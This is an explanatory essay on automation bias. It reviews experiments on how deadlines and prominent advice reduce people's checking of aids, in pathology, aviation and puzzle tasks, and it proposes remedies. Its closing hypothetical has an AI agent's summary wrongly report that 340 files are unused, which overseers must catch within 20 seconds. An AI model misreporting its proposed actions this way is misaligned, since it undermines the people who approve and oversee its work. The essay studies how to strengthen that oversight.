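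Participants could also only answer pass or fail, so the experiment can't show that they moved towards the truth and stopped too soon. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to record which facts people read and ask for a probability instead of a verdict. They would also need to describe the AI's accuracy correctly, since the predictions in the main test were right only 58% of the time.

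In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Overall performance was roughly the same as with other ways of dividing the time, but when participants also saw information about the AI's confidence, this arrangement helped them reject predictions that were both wrong and uncertain.

### Which stage the deadline shortens

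If people answer before they see the advice, a deadline should make them more likely to keep their own answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* summarises a 2023 study by Cao, Gomez and Huang that tested this. People made an initial decision, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Giving them less time for the initial decision did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, while giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it.

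This fits the idea that adjustment takes time. Such a deadline reduces the influence of advice, whether good or bad. Participants may also have had no time to take in the recommendation, which would produce the same result without anchoring. In the pathology experiment, participants saw the AI's figure from the start and had no separate stage for reconsidering, so time pressure could only have increased the figure's influence.

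*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* reports two experiments by Swaroop and colleagues using fictional medical puzzles. Participants had to choose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. For each puzzle, the AI recommended a medicine and gave a one-line explanation. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the AI's advice first gave the same answer as the AI for 51% of its wrong or second-best recommendations without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not significant. But people kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked either with timers throughout or without any.

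| When the advice appeared | Timers | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Same answer as bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| Never | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Before the first answer | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Before the first answer | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| After the first answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| After the first answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

(The best medicine scored 1 and a second-best one 0.5. "Bad advice" includes both wrong and second-best recommendations.)

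In the study with separate timed and untimed groups, the timers significantly increased agreement with bad advice when the advice came first (*p* = 0.008). The pathologists all worked both with and without the countdown, so habits carried over from one condition to the other may have hidden part of the countdown's effect on them.

The increase barely lowered the average score, which fell by 0.03 with advice and by 0.15 without it. Hurried participants who saw the advice first earned about 1.08 points per minute, compared with 0.83 for those who saw it afterwards and 0.61 for unhurried participants who saw it first. Following the AI more often was therefore a good way to get through many aliens. A doctor whose mistakes could kill a patient would have to give accuracy much more weight than it had in the scoring system.

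People also differed in ways the averages don't show. Those who often followed bad advice in the first half of the second experiment tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of difficult puzzles under time pressure, the half of participants who over-relied most scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The other half scored about the same either way, so for them, answering before seeing the advice mostly just added time.

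### Checking a fluent written answer

The alien puzzles also show that an explanation can make it easy to check that advice is acceptable but leave it difficult to check that it is best. The AI's explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to its recommendation. A participant could quickly confirm that a second-best medicine would work, but to find a better one she had to go through the other rules herself. If she stopped after confirming that the medicine worked, she would not know whether there was a better one.

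Written answers from language models can have the same weakness. A doctor who reads a proposed diagnosis can check the patient's notes for each symptom it mentions, but this won't reveal an alternative diagnosis or a test result that the answer left out. To find those, she has to think through the case without following the model's argument, which is much of the work the answer seemed to save her.

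A written answer also contains many claims that could be wrong. Suppose an answer makes 12 factual claims, each of which has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%.

If a written answer contains 12 claims and each takes 20 seconds to check, checking them all takes four minutes. A doctor with one minute can check only three, so if one claim is wrong and she picks at random, she has a 25% chance of finding it. She can do better if she knows which claims are doubtful, but that is hard to tell when the whole answer is written in the same confident style.

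Reading the answer also takes time. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds to read, and a doctor with two minutes for the decision has 45 seconds left for the patient's notes. A red or green circle takes almost no time to read. A deadline that leaves enough time to check a one-word verdict could therefore stop people from checking the same verdict when the aid adds three paragraphs of reasons.

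However, a written answer can also make checking faster. One that quotes the relevant line of a laboratory report and gives its location may save the doctor several minutes of searching. This benefit depends on the reasons leading her to independent evidence rather than only making the conclusion sound plausible, as the explanations in the document-checking experiment may have done.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, from May 2026, describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial is relevant to written advice, but it does not show how a deadline would affect this bias. The article also cites reviews from 2025 as confirming that automation bias is more common under time pressure. The results of experiments with yes-or-no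 verdicts and numerical estimates are too mixed to support such a general claim.

None of the time-pressure experiments described here used long written answers, so applying their results to a page of fluent advice is an inference. The pathologists received a percentage with two example cells, Rastogi's participants received a pass-or-fail prediction, and Swaroop's received a recommendation with one line of explanation.

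A direct test would give doctors the same case and the same wrong diagnosis, either as a bare recommendation or with a written argument. Within each group, some would have two minutes and others ten. The patient's notes would stay hidden until the doctor opened them, so that researchers could tell from a log whether the written argument reduced checking or only delayed it. Some doctors should also work without advice under each time limit, because the case might be too hard to diagnose in two minutes even without the wrong advice.

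The researchers could also test for anchoring by asking participants for the probability of each possible diagnosis instead of a single choice. Varying the probability stated in the written answer, while keeping its argument the same, would show how far that number shifted participants' estimates.

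## Judging which mechanism to expect in a given task, and what to do about it

Most experiments on time pressure or prominence varied only one of the two. In real tasks, time pressure and prominent output usually occur together. The shift supervisor at the nuclear plant sees a flashing message and has little time to respond, so anyone predicting her behaviour needs to know whether the flashing affects her more when she is in a hurry.

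### Prominent advice and too little time

Thomas Wallsten and Curtis Barton's 1982 results supported the idea that people under time pressure process the most salient evidence first. Their participants weighed several uncertain clues without an automated aid. If people with an aid do the same, salience and time pressure should reinforce each other, because people who run out of time will miss the least salient evidence.

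Suppose the supervisor has five sources of information, each of which takes two seconds to read. She reads them in order of salience, starting with the computer's message, and the coolant gauge is fourth. With ten seconds she reads all five, so the order makes little difference. If she has only six seconds, she reads three and doesn't reach the gauge. Making the gauge the second most salient source would prevent an error only under the six-second limit, because with ten seconds she reads it anyway.

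Salience can also affect decisions made without time pressure. *Salience in learning in a probabilistic environment* concerns experiments in which people learn from experience how well different cues predict an event. Even after hundreds of trials, people relied more on salient cues than on equally valid but less salient ones.

If a researcher calls a cue salient because people use it, she can't then explain their use of it by its salience. In 1992, Edgell and colleagues avoided this circularity by making only one of three cues relevant at a time. They treated the cues as equally salient if people used each one to the same extent when it was relevant. A researcher could use this method to match the salience of an aid's message and a gauge, then make the two conflict. If people still favoured the message, its salience would not be the reason.

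Experiments on aircraft icing show how harmful wrong advice can be when a decision is urgent. Ice on the wings or tailplane can make an aircraft stall, but some of the correct responses to the two are opposites, so a pilot who misdiagnoses the problem can make it worse. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the icing problem, and nine had a command display that recommended an action.

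Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of encounters. Those with an aid stalled in 18% when its information was accurate and in 89% when it was wrong. If the encounters were equally difficult, (89 − 30) / 89, or about two-thirds, of the stalls that followed wrong information would not have happened without the aid. An aid with these effects reduces stalls overall only if it is wrong less than about 17% of the time, because

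0.83 × 18% + 0.17 × 89% ≈ 30%.

Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command, or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A command may attract more attention than a status report, but it also saves the pilot a step. If the display only identifies tailplane ice, she still has to recall the right response, which gives her another chance to notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should. The effect of familiarity suggests that pilots drew on their own knowledge, when they had some, as well as the display. Pilots with either type of display had to act quickly, so the experiment can't show whether commands would do as much harm with more time.

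McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, ran a similar experiment with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. They did not replicate the earlier difference between status and command displays. That difference came from groups of only nine pilots, so it could have been due to chance. Instructors may also know more about icing than most pilots and be more willing to question a command.

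The case for status displays has some support from outside aviation. In 2007, Ericka Rovira and colleagues published an experiment in which people used automated aids to choose which enemy units to engage in a simulated battle. Some aids organised the available information, and others recommended a decision. At the higher of the two reliability levels tested, a wrong output reduced accuracy more when the aid recommended a decision than when it organised information. At the lower level, wrong outputs from both kinds of aid reduced accuracy. People who had learned that an aid was usually right may have stopped inspecting the information behind its recommendations.

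Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, varied time pressure instead. They gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios that required them to open information to reach a diagnosis and a decision. Under time pressure, the pilots searched much less and made less accurate diagnoses, and both effects were worse when some of the information conflicted.

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that pilots generally responded to a conflict between instruments by taking longer, opening more information and double-checking more of it. A time limit that is ample when all the instruments agree may therefore be far too short when they disagree, which is when checking matters most.

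It made no difference whether the pilots' first piece of information came from an automated source or from somewhere else. The source should have mattered if they had cut their search short because they thought the automation had more authority. Time pressure seems instead to have reduced checking in general, so the errors in this experiment were not necessarily automation bias. The pilots' confidence also did not predict their accuracy, and those who had opened less information were more confident. When an auditor asks operators how sure they are, those who checked least may therefore report the most confidence.

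None of these experiments varied both the salience of an aid's advice and the time available. Wallsten and Barton came closest, but they didn't use an aid. The icing experiments and Rovira's changed the form of the advice but didn't compare short and long time limits. Mosier, Sethi and colleagues changed the time pressure and the source of the first information, but not how prominent that information was. We therefore still mostly have to infer how the two factors combine in automation bias.

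### What to expect from a task

To use the table below, an investigator has to classify a task by salience and by time. For salience, she can watch where new users look first and check whether they have to do anything to see the contrary evidence. Evidence behind a click is less salient than advice already on the screen. For time, she can measure how long competent people take to check the advice without time pressure, and compare that with the time they have in the task.

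| Advice compared with other evidence | Time | Expected mechanism | Behaviour that would confirm it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More salient | Short | Non-verification | The person decides without looking at the contrary evidence, and errs less when it is equally prominent | Inferred from separate studies of displays and deadlines |
| More salient | Ample | Misperceiving or misremembering, plus non-verification if checks are laborious | The person opens the evidence but can't report what it showed | Measured in the AutoCAMS experiments, but with few errors and no variation in salience |
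| Equally salient | Short | Incomplete checking, or anchoring if the aid's number comes first | The person stops partway through the evidence, or her estimate moves when only the aid's number changes | Inferred, and weak |
| Equally salient | Ample | Few errors if the evidence is clear, discounting if it is ambiguous | The person reports the contrary evidence correctly and explains why she overruled it | Measured for clear evidence in written scenarios, inferred for ambiguous evidence |

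Of the inferred predictions, the one with the most support is that people will fail to verify prominent advice when the deadline is short. In the luggage and letter-search experiments, a deadline and an aid each reduced searching. Eye-tracking data would count against the prediction if hurried people looked at the gauge that contradicted the automated message as often as unhurried people did and still followed the message.

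AutoCAMS provides the best evidence on tasks with prominent advice and ample time, because students could finish their checks before acting. But the groups differed in how many of the students who erred had opened every necessary reading, so misperceiving is a strong candidate in such tasks but can't be safely predicted.

When advice and evidence are equally prominent but time is short, a person may follow the aid more only because she has less evidence of her own, as the face-matching results suggest. An investigator who labelled this discounting would mistakenly blame how she weighed the evidence rather than how little she had.

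The quality of the evidence matters most when people have time to look at everything. A gauge that clearly reads normal, as in Skitka's written scenarios, needs little interpretation. But a reader who sees a faint shadow on a mammogram may dismiss it because the aid didn't mark it.

One workplace can fit several rows of the table. Mosier describes a 2004 analysis of incident reports in which pilots tended to react to familiar patterns when they had traffic problems in good visibility, but to cross-check their instruments when equipment failed. An investigator should therefore classify each kind of case separately. She should also compare the aid's accuracy with the person's, because hurried people who follow a better aid may be making a sensible choice.

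### Getting people to look

If people err because they never see the contrary evidence, putting it beside the advice makes it easier to check but does not guarantee that they will look. In Skitka's flight simulation, the gauges were directly below the aid's messages, and students still followed about two-thirds of the wrong directives. The SEEV model of attention predicts that a flashing message can draw attention away from a steady gauge even when the two are close together.

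A designer can therefore expect putting the critical reading in the same line as the advice to help more than moving a whole panel closer. The reading would have to appear with every piece of advice, right or wrong, just as a flashing gauge would have to flash each time. None of the experiments here isolated this design, so it needs to be tested under a deadline.

Giving people more time is the most direct remedy when they want to check the output but can't finish. It helped in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, but participants still missed a third of the false predictions even at the longest time limit. Extra time also doesn't help someone who has decided that checking is unnecessary.

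Other work can use up the extra time. The 2017 NASA report by Mosier and colleagues describes how the pilots of American Airlines Flight 1400 interrupted their engine-fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were returning to the airport. Investigators attributed the aircraft's later failures partly to the delay in completing critical items, including shutting off fuel to the burning engine. The pilots had the right procedure but needed someone else to handle the other tasks until they finished it.

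Reminders take fewer resources than extra time or staff, but neither the "Verify" prompt nor the instruction to check helped significantly in Skitka's crew study. The prompt appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so it didn't help students choose which ones to check. It also added to the aid's message without making any gauge easier to see.

A second person did not help significantly either. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which one student flew and the other helped to monitor the instruments. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31%. If a pilot and a co-pilot each missed 31% independently, they would both miss only

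0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 10%.

The lack of such improvement suggests that their misses were not independent. Both students had the same aid, so when it gave no alert, it could mislead both at once. The co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which Skitka included to represent a co-pilot's other duties. Diffusion of responsibility may have contributed too. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes in groups of three as they did alone.

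The students in that simulation were amateurs, but a companion study at NASA Ames found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots too. The study had no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether a second pilot made any difference.

The students who benefited from an explanation of automation bias still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The explanation had no effect on omission errors, although it included advice to watch the instruments when the aid was silent.

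Omission errors may need a different remedy because the aid gives no warning when the person ought to check, so there is nothing for a "Verify" prompt to appear beside. The person could instead check the instruments on a fixed schedule, whether or not the aid has raised an alarm. These checks would take time from other work, so an organisation would have to decide which readings are important enough to justify them.

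### Getting people to take in what they see

Forcing a supervisor to open the coolant gauge won't help if she looks at it without registering the number. One way to make her register it is to require her to enter the reading before she can act. The automated advice must not contain the number, or she could copy it. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, a student who had to enter the nitrogen flow could not have completed the step correctly while believing the flow was normal.

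This remedy is an inference from the students' mistaken recollections, and it could do harm under a strict deadline. If typing one value takes five seconds, the supervisor may skip two other checks. The supervisor should therefore have to enter only the reading that best separates a correct alarm from a false one. For an alarm with no such reading, forced entry would mostly add work.

The display also has to make clear what a reading means. On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains several miles short of Strasbourg airport. The pilots seem to have intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, for which the setting was "−33". In the active mode, that setting produced a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The crash shows that evidence in plain view can still mislead, although this was not the usual kind of commission error, because no aid had recommended the setting.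 Mosier argues that cockpit displays often look simple enough to understand at a glance when they require careful reading.

For the same reason, a designer who moves contrary evidence next to the advice should label the figure and give its normal range rather than just copy it. If the display reads "Coolant flow 98% (normal: 90–110%)" instead of "98", the supervisor can see the contradiction without remembering the safe limits. This should help most when she has only a second or two, since recalling the limits takes time.

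Status displays can serve a similar purpose by leaving the person some thinking to do. A pilot who has to choose her own response to "tailplane ice" can't act without considering what the diagnosis means. But the advantage of status displays has failed to replicate, so it is unwise to rely on them alone. A status display can also report the wrong problem, and a pilot who believes it will then choose the wrong response even if her reasoning is sound.

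### Changing how much weight people give the aid

Someone who knows what the gauges read and overrules them needs a better idea of which source is likely to be right, not a more noticeable gauge. Students who saw each source's exact reliability in the airplane scenario mostly followed the more reliable one. Showing people the aid's failures during training also reduced errors in AutoCAMS, though it may have worked partly by making them check more thoroughly.

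An operator can't tell from an aid's overall reliability which of its outputs to doubt. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, half of the pilots received continual updates on the aid's confidence, while the other half knew only its overall reliability. The pilots who received updates had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

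These reversals suggest that some of the confidence display's benefit came after the first decision. A pilot who knew that the aid's confidence was low could treat her response as provisional and watch how the aircraft reacted. This is useful when there is too little time to verify the advice beforehand, but only if the first action can be undone, unlike a supervisor's decision to dump thousands of gallons of water into the reactor core.

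Confidence displays work only if the aid's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Suppose an aid gives 100 diagnoses, ten of them wrong, and a doctor has time to check 20. If she chooses at random, she will find two errors on average. If the aid gives low confidence to 20 diagnoses, including eight of the wrong ones, she can check those and find eight errors. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, she will again find only two on average, and she may have become too sure of the other 80 diagnoses.

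People respond to such figures. Spain (2009) asked 115 participants to find military targets in simulated radar images, using an imperfect aid whose advice came with a confidence level of 25%, 50% or 75%. This confidence level influenced how much participants trusted and complied with the aid, as did the aid's level of expertise, which Spain varied between novice and expert. A confidence figure unrelated to accuracy could therefore change people's behaviour just as a good one does, so an organisation should test the figure before displaying it.

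Asking for the person's own judgement first is another way to limit the aid's influence. In the timed alien puzzles, people agreed with bad advice less often when it came after their first answer, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. This remedy therefore suits tasks where the time limit leaves enough time for both a first judgement and a second look.

A remedy that reduces commission errors may also make people reject good advice. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, accurate aids cut stalls from 30% to 18%, but the stall rate after wrong information was 89%. A warning that persuaded pilots to ignore the aid completely would prevent the extra stalls caused by wrong information, but it would also remove the 12-point benefit of accurate information. An organisation testing a remedy needs to measure decisions after both right and wrong advice, then weight the results by the aid's actual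 error rate.

### Approving an AI agent's action in 20 seconds

A hypothetical case shows how the steps fit together. A company uses an AI agent to tidy its shared files. Before the agent deletes anything, an employee has 20 seconds to approve or reject its proposal. In a 60-word summary at the top of the screen, the agent reports that 340 files are temporary and that nobody has used them for 90 days. The file activity log, one click away, shows that someone opened 12 of them yesterday.

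The company should begin by timing the check. Reading the summary at 240 words a minute takes 15 seconds, and opening the log and finding the relevant entries takes another 17. A full check therefore takes 32 seconds, which is 12 more than the employee has. The summary is also much more salient than the log. Based on the table, the company should therefore expect non-verification. That is an inference from flight simulators, luggage screening and similar tasks, which differ in many ways from approving an agent's actions.

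The source of the log also matters. If the file system records each access automatically, the log can expose a mistake in the agent's summary. If the agent writes both the log and the summary, the same misunderstanding could appear in both, and an employee who compared them would find no discrepancy.

The company can then test the prediction. It gives each of 100 employees one wrong proposal among many correct ones, and blocks the deletion so no files are lost. It records clicks to see who opened the log. Immediately after the decision, it asks each employee whether anyone had used the files recently. Suppose 60 employees approve the wrong proposal.

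| What the employee did | Wrong approvals | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the log | 51 | Non-verification |
| Opened the log but did not report the recent use | 6 | Misperceiving or misremembering |
| Reported the recent use but approved anyway | 3 | Discounting |

In this invented result, 85% of the errors involved no check, so enforced checking could have prevented at most 85% of them. Another group should see the log without the summary, under the same 20-second limit. If many of them also approve the deletion, the log is too hard to interpret in that time, and the summary is not the main problem.

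Next, the company tries a remedy that matches the suspected mechanism. For 100 other employees, it adds a line to the summary, in the same type, that gives the number of files opened in the past week. The line appears with every proposal, usually with a zero. If wrong approvals fall from 60 to 18, the share of errors that depended on the hidden evidence is

(60 − 18) / 60 = 70%.

This is a better estimate of non-verification's contribution than the 85% from the click record, although the new line also makes the evidence easier to interpret. The company should check that employees still approve correct proposals at about the same rate. If they now reject half of those too, they may have become suspicious of every deletion without getting better at recognising the wrong ones.

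For the remaining errors, the company could allow more time, but whether that is worthwhile depends on what it would cost to undo a mistake. Suppose one proposal in 50 is wrong, a check of the log takes 17 seconds, and it exposes 90% of the errors. Using the earlier rule, checking saves time if

0.9 × 0.02 × *L* > 17,

where *L* is the time in seconds that a wrong deletion would waste. The break-even point is about 944 seconds, or 16 minutes. If the company can restore the files from a backup in ten minutes, a rushed approval may be acceptable. If restoring them would take two hours, the check saves an average of 130 seconds for a cost of 17, and the 20-second limit is a false economy. The company could keep the short limit for deletions that are easy to reverse and remove it for the others.

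The software should also hold the proposal if time runs out before the employee answers. If it treats silence as approval, an employee who is still reading the log will approve the deletion by accident, and the records will wrongly suggest that she deferred to the agent.

Making the employee tick a box to confirm that she has checked the log would probably achieve little, because the box resembles the "Verify" prompt and she can tick it without opening anything. A longer explanation from the agent could make matters worse, because a 120-word summary would take 30 seconds to read and the time limit would expire before she finished.

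A remedy that works now may not suit a later version of the agent. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to adjust their reliance when an AI system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other sources. If an update reduced wrong proposals from one in 50 to one in 500, the break-even point for opening the log would rise from 16 minutes to more than two and a half hours. The company should therefore measure the agent's error rate again after each major update, before changing the time limit or telling employees how much to rely on the summary.
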